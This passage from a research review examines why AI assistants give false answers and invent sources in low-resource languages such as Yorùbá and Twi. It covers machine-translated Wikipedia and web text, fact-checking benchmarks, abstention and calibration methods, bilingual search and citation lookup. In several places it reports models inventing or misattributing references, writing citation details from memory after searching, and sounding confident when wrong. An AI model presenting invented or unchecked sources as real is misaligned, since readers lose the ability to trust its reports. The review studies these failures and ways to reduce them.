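Suppose a reader gives the blogger's figure a 50% chance of being right. If an independent Yorùbá source would contain the figure 80% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, finding it there raises the chance to 94%. A translation repeats the figure whether it is right or wrong, so finding it in one should leave the chance at 50%.

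If a search returned both the English survey report and the Yorùbá version of the blog post, an assistant answering a question in Yorùbá might rely on the blog post, even though the report is the better source, because models tend to follow documents in the language of the question.

### Changed sources in translated Wikipedia articles

The clearest evidence of damage to citations comes from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. A language model drafts each translation, and the translator is supposed to check every sentence and citation before publishing it.

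In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reported that Wikipedia editors had found sourcing errors when they checked some of this work. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, found that the page did not mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources.

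Most of these errors are misattributions to works that exist. They are easy to miss in a translation because a reader may assume the footnotes were copied unchanged from an article that other editors had already checked.

Some of the errors may come from material that translators add, rather than from translation itself. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, attributes the worst case to a translator who added material, including a citation to an unrelated page. He thinks the AI draft made the addition easier to overlook.

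OKA also evaluated its own process in late 2025, using 119 articles and ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning, but because this is a share of errors, it does not show how often a translated sentence is wrong. It also excludes the errors that translators missed, which are the ones that reach readers.

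The evaluation covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. An OKA job advertisement quoted by 404 Media, apparently from an earlier period, listed a workload of 5 to 20 articles a week for up to 40 hours of work, and pay of $397 a month. At 40 hours, that leaves two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann replied that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that in some of the problem cases output was unusually high for the time spent.

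Wikipedia's editors still allow OKA's translations but have set a rule for blocking its translators. An OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months about text that fails verification will be blocked if anyone finds a further example. Editors may then delete that person's contributions unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them. OKA accepted the rule and told its translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they had not checked by hand. It also began using a second language model to compare each translation with its original, in addition to human review.

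Zimmermann says that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for problems of this kind, and that widespread failures would have led to mass deletions. This is a fair argument that most of the articles aren't bad. But editors have to open the source to catch these problems, and Lebleu found errors after checking only a few articles, so the true rate is probably higher.

The examples in the news report were translations into English, and about half of OKA's output is in Spanish and Portuguese. The examples show what can happen to citations in translation, but they aren't evidence about small editions. The English edition has many active editors, one of whom looked up the page about the La Bourdonnaye family. The Yorùbá and Twi editions have so few active editors that a similar error would probably last much longer.

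### Small Wikipedia editions

Much of the evidence on small Wikipedia editions comes from Jacob Judah's investigation for MIT Technology Review, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). It reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, began by deleting almost everything in it. People who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of the edition using machine translation. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on the investigation, many pages looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were unreadable or wrong.

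The investigation also gives figures for other editions. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated, from their knowledge of the editions rather than a count, that 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine itself audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

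A count by Chen (2026) makes the volunteers' range look believable. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen looked for articles on 150 widely known concepts, such as democracy and DNA, in 20 Wikipedia editions. The Swahili edition had usable articles on 106 of them, and Chen flagged 44 of those (41.5%) as made with Wikipedia's translation tool or by bots. People may have carefully corrected many of the 44, so they aren't necessarily bad articles. Articles on famous concepts may also differ from the rest of the edition, since they are obvious candidates for translation.

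On 12 September 2025, about two weeks before the magazine published its investigation, Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the decision, reproduced in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Machine-generated text had often been nonsense, and a single active administrator had to find and delete it. Any remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. No later figures seem to exist for Inuktitut or for the four African editions.

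Unreadable text and false claims also pose different risks. A Greenlandic speaker will notice that a page is nonsense, and a model that trains on it will probably learn bad Greenlandic. A wrong fertility rate in a fluent Yorùbá sentence is harder to notice. The reports about small editions mostly concern bad language, so they only indirectly support the idea that false facts spread in the same way.

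### Machine-translated text on the wider web

Wikipedia is a small part of the text developers collect. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues looked for machine translation in web pages that Common Crawl copied between 2017 and 2020. They grouped 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages into 2.2 billion sets of translations.

The method relies on the size of the groups. A sentence that exists in eight or more languages is more likely to be machine-translated than one that exists in two, because people seldom translate ordinary web pages into that many languages. Translation quality, measured automatically, supports this: it averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Translated sentences belonged to groups covering an average of 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text, and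 8.6 in the ten with the least.

The study also reports that, of the sentences with at least one translation, 57.1% appeared in three or more languages. This is not the share of the web that is machine-translated, because the total leaves out sentences with no translation. Only 9.4% of English sentences had a translation.

The conclusion that much of the available text in low-resource languages is machine-generated is partly an inference. Thompson and colleagues had no sentence totals for the 36 languages with the least text, so they could not calculate what share of the sentences in those languages had translations. They measured translation quality only among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Their sentence-matching software is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones, which may have inflated the groups of matched sentences.

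A claim's topic affects how likely it is to spread through translation. When linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences available in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more, while law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. Most of a sample of 100 conversation and opinion sentences available in eight or more languages came from low-effort advice articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Mass translation therefore seems more likely to carry lifestyle advice into Yorùbá than a fertility rate, although the share of text about health hardly changed.

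#### Newer counts

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a project to build a Yiddish language model, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual training collection made from Common Crawl. The researchers looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of a site, ran a second language detector, and inspected hundreds of sites by hand. At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine-translated and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, so more than half were not ordinary Yiddish writing.

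This is the most direct evidence that machine-translated pages reach training collections. The count is recent, but the mC4 data it uses predates ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about pages made with newer tools. Thompson and colleagues did not expect their results to apply to languages without machine translation, but the newer tools cover far more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system for 1,600 languages.

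Asking speakers to read samples does not easily produce better figures. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another multilingual collection, speakers of 23 languages marked documents as unnatural if they contained, for example, lists of search terms or very obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the text as unnatural and another 1%. This kind of check would miss good translations. Software is also unreliable here. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes an Italian contributor with 57 articles that one detector flagged as AI-generated and another did not. According to the contributor's notes, the articles were translations from French.

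#### From the page to the model

A page can be on the web and still be filtered out of a model's training data. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) tested filters for cleaning Wikipedia text and found that editions with a larger share of bot-written articles tended to lose a larger share of their articles (a correlation of −0.56 between the bot share and the share that remained). Much of this loss seemed to come from removing near-duplicates. That step removes articles that bots generate by the thousand from one template, but it probably misses translated articles, which may have no near-duplicates in their own language.

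Even a translated page that ends up in the training data may have little effect, because models learn rare facts poorly from a single mention. The risk is greater when many sites carry versions of the same translation, or when a language has so little text that a few sites make up much of it. None of these studies traced a false answer back to a translated page, so it is unknown how often models pick up false claims this way.

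Search could complete it more easily, since one page is enough. Researchers could test this step with little effort by looking for English originals of the apparently Twi pages in Nguyen and colleagues' audit of mental-health answers.

### Checking claims in African languages

To stop a false Yorùbá claim, someone would have to find evidence about it, pick out the relevant sentences and decide whether they support it. *AfrIFact* contains 18,256 claims and tests each step separately in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu, with English for comparison.

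Half of the dataset concerns health. Because the researchers lacked suitable health documents written in the ten languages, they used 93 English articles from the World Health Organization. Annotators wrote 848 claims in English, and people translated the articles and claims into every language. For the other half, on culture and news, annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia and news articles already in each language.

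The table gives the health results for the model with the best African average at each step. The first three rows are ranking scores from 0 to 1, and the last is the percentage of correct answers.

| Step | English | Ten African languages | Yorùbá | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the document in the claim's language | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Find its versions in all eleven languages | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
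| Find the evidence within the document | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Judge the claim, given the document | 88% | 83% | 82% | 79% |

At least with a strong model, finding evidence is a bigger problem than judging it. When judging evidence, GPT-5.2 (last row) scored only about 6 points lower on average in the African languages than in English. The score for finding the right sentences fell by 45%, and the score for finding the document in the claim's own language fell by a third. A model that can read a whole document may not need the sentence-finding step, which would leave document search as the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues found the same in tests with documents in twelve languages.

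*AfrIFact* also reports that search scores fall by roughly 50 to 70% when versions in other languages count as relevant. Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A relevant document at rank *i* adds 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) to the total for the top ten, which is then divided by the highest possible total. A search that put the Yorùbá document first and found none of the other ten versions would score 1 when only Yorùbá counts, but 0.22 when all eleven do. The results would be just as useful to someone who needs one good page. For the fertility rate, though, the only good page may be in English, and the low scores in the second row suggest that a Yorùbá search could easily miss it.

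Translation may also explain some of the difficulty in finding evidence. BM25, a simple method that matches words, scored 0.78 at finding the right sentences in English health articles but averaged 0.38 in the African-language versions. Annotators wrote the English claims while looking at the article and probably reused its words, whereas separate translations of an article and a claim can use different words for the same thing. With claims about culture and news written directly in Shona, BM25 scored 0.80, slightly above its 0.75 in English. But it scored only 0.35 in Yorùbá, so translation cannot be the whole explanation.

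Open-weight models had more trouble with the final judgement, which was to choose "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". Many scored about 33%, no better than chance. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, rose from 34% to 77% on health claims after seeing three worked examples. Without examples, it apparently failed more because it misunderstood the task than because it had trouble reading the languages.

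Highlighting the evidence sentences did not consistently help either. The models had the full document in both versions of the test, and the highlighted sentences only repeated part of it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that models often rely on what they already know.

A perfect score on this test would not be enough to stop the loop. The test covers whether a document supports a claim, and the Yorùbá version of the blog post does support the claim that the fertility rate was 4. A checker would also have to notice that the page is a translation and judge the original.

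### The case for translation

Removing translated text would often leave readers with nothing. If Swahili Wikipedia deleted the 44 articles that Chen flagged, it would cover 62 of the 150 concepts instead of 106. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that editors in African languages struggle partly because they have few sources in those languages, and argues that tools for creating articles would help them. Zimmermann argues that a well-sourced translation gives later editors something to correct and extend.

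Translated text can also help models learn a language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) provides a trillion tokens of training text machine-translated into 36 languages. The paper cites earlier studies of Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on translated text did about as well on standard language-understanding tests as models trained on text by native writers. It also acknowledges that multilingual models often lack a community's cultural and idiomatic knowledge, which translated English text is unlikely to supply. Developers who make such a collection know that it is translated, but those who collect translated web pages often do not.

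Wikipedia editions in small languages can also use automation while keeping human review. In *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*, the National Library of Wales describes a project that aimed to add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music to the Welsh Wikipedia. Information boxes and images needed no translation because they came directly from Wikidata, which already holds some information in Welsh. AI reduced the work on the articles, while people remained responsible for the content. The project had government funding and the support of a national library, whereas the Greenlandic edition had one active administrator.

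A Yorùbá page that correctly translated the survey's finding on the fertility rate and linked to the English table would be more useful to many readers than the report itself. It would not independently confirm the figure, but the link would make that clear.

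## What reduces false answers and invented sources

An assistant that doesn't know Nigeria's fertility rate can decline to give one, but current models rarely decline on their own. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu (six and eight of 400 questions). Developers can easily make a model decline more often, but it is much harder to make it decline the questions it would get wrong.

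### Asking the model to check its own answer

The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is, but this can fail in languages with little text. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found that Aya-13B, a multilingual open model, gave the same confidence (0.8, for example) to almost every question in a low-resource language. They proposed a longer check:

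1. The model answers the question.
2. The same model reviews that answer in three languages related to the language of the question, writing a paragraph in each.
3. The model reads the reviews and decides whether its answer is true. If it decides that the answer is false, it abstains.

Feng and colleagues chose languages that resemble the question's language in grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography, among other features. They expected reviews in several related languages to expose gaps that a review in one language would miss. They scored the result by

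abstain accuracy = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) ÷ all questions.

GPT-4 averaged 67.8% on machine-translated exam questions in seven South Asian languages with reviews in related languages, compared with 61.7% with reviews in English and 61.3% with reviews in the language of the question. The method scored 78.5% in eight high-resource languages.

A model that would get only 35% of the questions right can score 65% on abstain accuracy by declining all of them, so a gain of six points does not show that users got more right answers. The method also takes five model calls per question instead of one. Developers can't avoid the extra calls by deciding once in English whether to abstain and reusing that decision, because decisions to abstain overlapped far less between unrelated languages (48%) than between related ones (75%).

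Some of the reviews are wrong. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter them by having the model judge its answer several times with and without the reviews. It uses the reviews only if they change the verdict by more than the verdict without them differs from a coin toss. With GPT-4o, this raised abstain accuracy from 72.5% to 73.8% on the exam questions and from 73.0% to 75.4% on a test of common sense, which are small gains for roughly twenty model calls per question. Because the filter measures how much a review changes the verdict, it could let through a review that is persuasive but wrong.

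A cheaper option for developers with access to a model's internal activity is to estimate confidence from its middle layers. *Shared Doubt* (2026) describes software that does this and also works in languages it wasn't trained on. But Datta and colleagues found that one type of detector trained only on English was barely better than chance in Bengali and Urdu, so developers would have to test such software in each language. Changing the language of the instruction that tells a model to check an answer makes less difference. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, it shifted calibration error by up to 0.04, while average errors were between 0.27 and 0.37.

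### Comparing answers across languages

Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used other languages to produce answers instead of reviews:

1. Translation software puts a multiple-choice question into six languages.
2. The model answers in each language, and the software translates the answers back.
3. The method selects the answer that is most similar, on average, to all of them.
4. It calculates a confidence from the similarity between the selected answer and each of the others. Similarities above 0.8 count one and a half times.
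5. If the confidence is below a cutoff, the model declines.

With *s*ᵢ for the similarity to each of the *n* other answers, and *w*ᵢ for its weight (1.5 or 1),

confidence = Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ *n*.

Suppose a model answers the question of which agency runs Nigeria's census in four languages. Three answers are versions of "National Population Commission" and one is "National Bureau of Statistics". The method selects one of the first three. If its similarities to the others are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 (invented numbers, like those below), the confidence is (1.5 × 0.95 + 1.5 × 0.90 + 0.50) ÷ 3, or 1.09. This is above Duwal's cutoff of 0.70 for the model Aya Expanse, so the model would answer. If the four answers named four different agencies, and the selected answer's similarities to the others were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the confidence would be 0.50 and the model would decline.

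This method would work less well for the fertility rate. Software that compares whole sentences might treat "4.1 children per woman" and "5.9 children per woman" as agreement because the wording is almost identical. Numbers would need an exact comparison.

Duwal tested five open models on 200 questions per language, with and without the method. With the method, the best score rose from 24.5% to 42.0% in Bengali, from 28.5% to 34.2% in Swahili and from 62.0% to 71.6% in English, but fell from 39.0% to 29.4% in Yorùbá. Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the fall, since the translation software has a published quality score of 13.8 for English to Yorùbá and 37.9 for English to Swahili.

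The gains are hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The score without the method is plain accuracy. The score with it also includes credit for declining questions the model would have got wrong, and is then multiplied by the share of questions answered. A model that is right 24.5% of the time could therefore raise its score to 27.9% by declining a quarter of the questions at random. The Bengali starting scores, from 5.5% to 24.5%, are no better than guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from answers that the scoring software could now match to an option.

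#### Why agreement can mislead

All the answers come from one model, so they are not independent. If the model learned a wrong figure from a widely copied English article, it can repeat that figure in six languages, and the method will treat the repetition as a sign of confidence. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about partnerships between companies, four models gave the same wrong answer in both test languages for 21.5% to 38.8% of the items. Those errors probably come from shared faulty reasoning rather than a shared text, but a check for agreement would still have accepted them.

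*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that the more often a model repeats one answer over ten attempts in the original language, the more often its answer in another language matches. A developer could therefore learn some of what cross-language agreement would show by asking a question ten times in Yorùbá, without translating it.

*When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, asking in several languages produced correct judgements that repeated attempts in one language had missed. But the analysis counted a success if any of the judgements was right, which favours variety. A user who receives six different answers still has to work out which one to trust.

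Other researchers want to make a model's answers agree more across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that the answers of four open models varied with the language, much more for people's occupations than for capital cities. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) proposes training that pushes a model's answers in each language towards its combined answers in all of them. This makes sense for reasoning problems, whose answers do not depend on language. It is riskier for local facts, because if the model has a fact right in only one language, the training may replace that answer with a wrong one from the other languages. Such training would also make agreement a weaker sign that an answer is true.

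Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, describe software that compares the two language versions of a question-answering system about maternal and infant health and flags answers that differ. A person then decides whether each flagged difference is an error. "What is jaundice?" should have the same answer in both languages, but "Who assists in childbirth?" may have different correct answers in different places. Because a person has to check each flagged pair, the method is practical for a clinic with a fixed set of questions but not for an assistant that accepts any question.

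### How many questions would go unanswered

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured how many questions a model could still answer if it had to be as reliable in African languages as in English. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered translated exam questions in 16 African languages. For each language, Grimbly ranked each model's answers by confidence and kept as many of the top-ranked ones as possible without exceeding that model's error rate in English. On average, the models could keep 7.6% of their answers and would have to decline the rest of the questions.

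Low accuracy and poor ranking each cause about half of that loss. With a perfect ranking, every right answer would come before every wrong one, and the share of questions a model could answer would be

accuracy in the African language ÷ accuracy in English.

This comes to about 51%, because the models were about half as accurate in the African languages. The figure falls further, to 7.6%, because the models were often more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

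Recalibration, a standard fix, does not help with this. It rescales a model's confidence to match how often the model is right, and it cut calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

The poor ranking may not be specific to African languages, because the tested models' confidence was about as poor a guide on the English questions that models in general found hardest. Translating the African-language questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and improved the ranking somewhat. The tested models are also well behind today's best assistants, which might need to decline to answer much less often.

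Newer commercial models still show a gap between languages, though on a different task. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity sorted 1,000 requests to a voice assistant into 59 categories, in 51 languages. A request went to a person whenever the system's confidence was below 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognised a request for the time with a confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English request went through automatically. It sorted 32% of all Swahili requests correctly but still sent them to a person, compared with 22% in English.

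Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of this. Among requests that a system got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 points on average. When Yao and colleagues used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, the English translations passed it more often by 25 to 33 points. In the main set of 51 languages, translating every request into English first cut the gap to about one point. Results may differ for factual questions, but the experiment shows that using a single threshold for all languages can withhold many correct answers from speakers of low-resource languages.

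Training a model further on a language can also make it more cautious without making it better at recognizing which questions to decline. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), models adapted to French and Greek declined more unsolvable mathematics problems in those languages when the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, but they also declined more solvable ones.

An unnecessary refusal harms a Yorùbá speaker more than an English speaker, who can usually find the fact on another page. So when an assistant has low confidence in an answer, it seems more useful to search than to refuse. If the search fails, the assistant can give the figure it has and say that it could not confirm it.

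### Using knowledge learned in English

Abstention does nothing for a model that has a fact in English and cannot produce it in another language. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, tried to improve that transfer through training. They first trained models on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences for each language, and then on 10,000 pairs of translated paragraphs. For an English sentence with vector *e*ᵢ and its Tamil translation with vector *t*ᵢ, the training reduces

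loss = −log [exp(sim(*e*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)/*τ*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(*e*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)/*τ*)].

Here sim is the similarity of two vectors, *τ* is a constant, and the sum covers every Tamil sentence in the batch. The loss is small when the English sentence is much closer to its translation than to the other Tamil sentences. Training on next-token prediction continued during this stage so that the models would retain what they had already learned.

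In the second stage, the models learned from 3,000 worked examples to reason in English, write a short English answer and then reply in the language of the question.

The test had 500 questions about Singaporean culture, which the models' training text covered only in English. Language experts accepted an answer only if it was complete and free of factual errors. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers.

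| Model and method | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English training text only | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| The same, with two retrieved passages | 53 | 50 | 30 |
| Gemma 7B, reasoning in English | 48 | 55 | 38 |
| Gemma 7B, full method | 71 | 66 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 74 | 63 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no added training | 42 | 50 | 24 |

Zheng and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in hallucinations of up to 62%, a figure that refers to the rise of 62 percentage points for Gemma in Chinese. In Tamil, learning to reason in English accounts for 37 of the 59 points gained. The method would probably add less to current models because they already have much of this benefit. Bajpai and colleagues found that two Gemini models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question.

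The comparison with retrieval favours the new method. The model that received passages had not learned to reason in English, and nobody tested the two methods together. Combining them might well work better than either alone.

Three things limit how much the method could help with the fertility question. It can only carry over facts that the model has in English, and even the strongest models answer few questions about Nigerian statistics correctly in English. Zheng and colleagues also found that details such as years, names and road numbers often remained wrong, and a fertility rate is a similar detail. Finally, they used their own unpublished collections of Malay and Tamil translations because they found no good public ones, and good translations into Twi would probably be even harder to find.

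The method also gives readers more answers that rest on English text without telling them so.

### Searching in two languages

A search can supply facts that a model never learned, but the assistant has to choose which languages to search in. Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, compared the options on 125 medical exam questions in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Basque and Kazakh. Nine open models received ten documents per question, either all in English, all in the language of the question, or half in each.

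Results in Spanish, French and Italian were best with English documents only, and adding documents in the language of the question made them worse. In Basque and Kazakh, results were best with both kinds of documents, which brought them level with the other languages. The table gives average accuracy in percent without a search and with English pages from the web.

| Language | No search | English web pages |
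|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 76.0 |
| Spanish | 69.4 | 77.2 |
| Basque | 55.6 | 68.2 |
| Kazakh | 54.4 | 66.9 |

English pages alone therefore gave Basque and Kazakh their 12 to 13 points, and the mixture added to that.

Yeginbergen and colleagues report that searching slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest models on average, perhaps because the pages conflicted with what the models had learned. But the effect varied by language. With English pages, the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen fell from 84.0% to 82.4% in English but rose from 53.6% to 65.6% in Basque and from 57.6% to 69.6% in Kazakh. Telling strong models not to search would therefore hurt the people who benefit most from searching.

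With 125 questions, a single score can be off by about eight points by chance. Medical facts are mostly the same everywhere, so English pages are unusually useful for medical questions. Local questions depend more on documents in the local language, but there may be few good ones. About 19% of the pages from English searches came from PubMed, an index of medical research, and 11% came from Wikipedia. These sources supplied less than 0.03% of the pages from searches in the other languages.

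Qi and Chen (2026) argue in *CroSearch-R1* that putting documents in several languages next to each other does not always work, because differences between the documents can cancel the benefit. They instead train a model to search in several rounds and use what it finds in other languages to supplement or correct the first results. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) also train a model to handle conflicts between documents in different languages. Both papers report improvements over simpler methods.

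For the fertility question, it would be sensible to search once in English, naming the survey, and once in Yorùbá. The English search is more likely to find the table, while the Yorùbá search may find a page that explains the number in words the reader knows. Searching in Yorùbá also lets the assistant truthfully say that it looked for a Yorùbá source. The extra search takes little computation compared with the twenty model calls used by more elaborate methods for deciding when not to answer.

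### Looking references up before showing them

Software can look up each reference in a registry before the user sees it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this on 931 scientific papers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for a full reference. All three could search the web and did so for 97% of the papers, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. The models got 93% of individual details right for famous papers but 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Often a model seemed to find the right paper and then write its details from memory.

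Rao and Callison-Burch tested two ways of using a tool that fetches the publisher's record. In the first, the model called the tool while searching, and the share of fully correct references rose from 46% to 69% for GPT-5 and from 53% to 70% for Claude. In the second, the model finished its reference, separate software fetched the record, and the model corrected the reference against it. This raised the share from 50.9% to 78.3% across all three models. The second method also made only 0.8% of the previously correct details wrong, compared with 4.8% for the first.

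The second result is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. According to the published procedure, the software looked up each paper using the test's own record of it, which an assistant wouldn't have, rather than the reference the model had written. When the model had to find the paper itself, the tool corrected 49% of missing details but only 15% of details that belonged to a different paper, because the model tended to look up the wrong paper too.

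The lookup found nothing in about 11% of attempts, and in those cases the model's own reference stayed unchanged. That may be acceptable when every requested paper exists, but with an assistant that sometimes invents sources, the unchanged references would be the ones that most need checking. The test also covers only English-language journals and conferences, which are far better indexed than Nigerian reports or Yorùbá books.

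Deleting every reference that a registry lacks would be worse. Suppose again that a model invents 35 of 100 references and that databases list 30% of the real works. The filter would remove all 35 inventions but also about 45 of the 65 real works, leaving 20. If the databases listed 95% of real works, it would remove only about three real ones. It is better to keep an unlisted reference and label it "not found", with the names of the databases searched.

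A registry lookup does not catch misattribution, because it never compares the source with the answer.

### Telling readers where an answer came from

An assistant can disclose its sources without new training data, and if it has searched the web, it already has most of what it needs. For the fertility question, it could give the rate in Yorùbá, name the survey, say that the report is in English and add that it found no Yorùbá source. It could also quote the English sentence or table heading for the figure alongside a Yorùbá translation.

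The quotation is useful even to a reader who knows no English, because someone else can compare it with the translation without searching a long report. Software can also search the cited page for an exact match to the quotation, which requires no knowledge of Yorùbá. This would catch an invented quotation and many invented sources. It would not catch a bad translation, but anyone who reads both languages could see the error.

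An assistant should say "no local source found" only after searching for one, and searching only in English is not enough. The wording also matters, because "no Yorùbá page found" does not mean that Nigeria has published nothing on the subject.

Researchers have apparently not tested whether labelling a source's language helps readers judge answers. The closest evidence is about expressions of certainty. Rathi and colleagues (2025), whose work Grimbly reviews, found that, in five high-resource languages, people rely heavily on these expressions and models often sound very certain when they are wrong. People would therefore probably notice a statement about a source, and a false one could mislead them. A useful experiment would show Yorùbá speakers right and wrong answers, with and without the English quotation, and count how often they accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right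 ones merely because the source was in English.

### Adding text that does not yet exist online

All of these remedies use existing text. Further training on it can make a model's Yorùbá more fluent, but models adapted to Nigerian languages still got most statistics about Nigeria wrong. Digitised records and new writing could supply facts that no model has been trained on.

Digitising one document would help a model that searches the web much more than one that answers from memory, because models seldom learn a fact reliably from a single mention. An archive that wants its records to improve answers soon should therefore publish them at stable web addresses that search engines can read, and not count on the next round of training.

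For official statistics, the most useful new text may be in English rather than Yorùbá. A statistics office could publish each main figure in an English sentence on an ordinary web page, as well as in a PDF table, and include the year, the definition and a link to the table. A Yorùbá version of the same page would give assistants an agreed translation of terms such as "total fertility rate" and give local readers a source they could check.

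Writing by native speakers can supply local knowledge that translated English text lacks, such as a town's history, a local remedy or how a dish is made. It also makes better tests. Grimbly's benchmarks are all translated from English, so they cannot measure how reliably a model abstains when it should on questions that only a local person would think to ask.

Online library catalogues would help even where the works themselves exist only on paper. If Nigerian university libraries put their catalogues online in a searchable form, an assistant could confirm that a Yorùbá book exists without having its text. Real local works would then be less likely to be mistaken for inventions, and a failed search would be stronger evidence that a source was invented. Typing in titles and authors is also much less work than scanning whole books.
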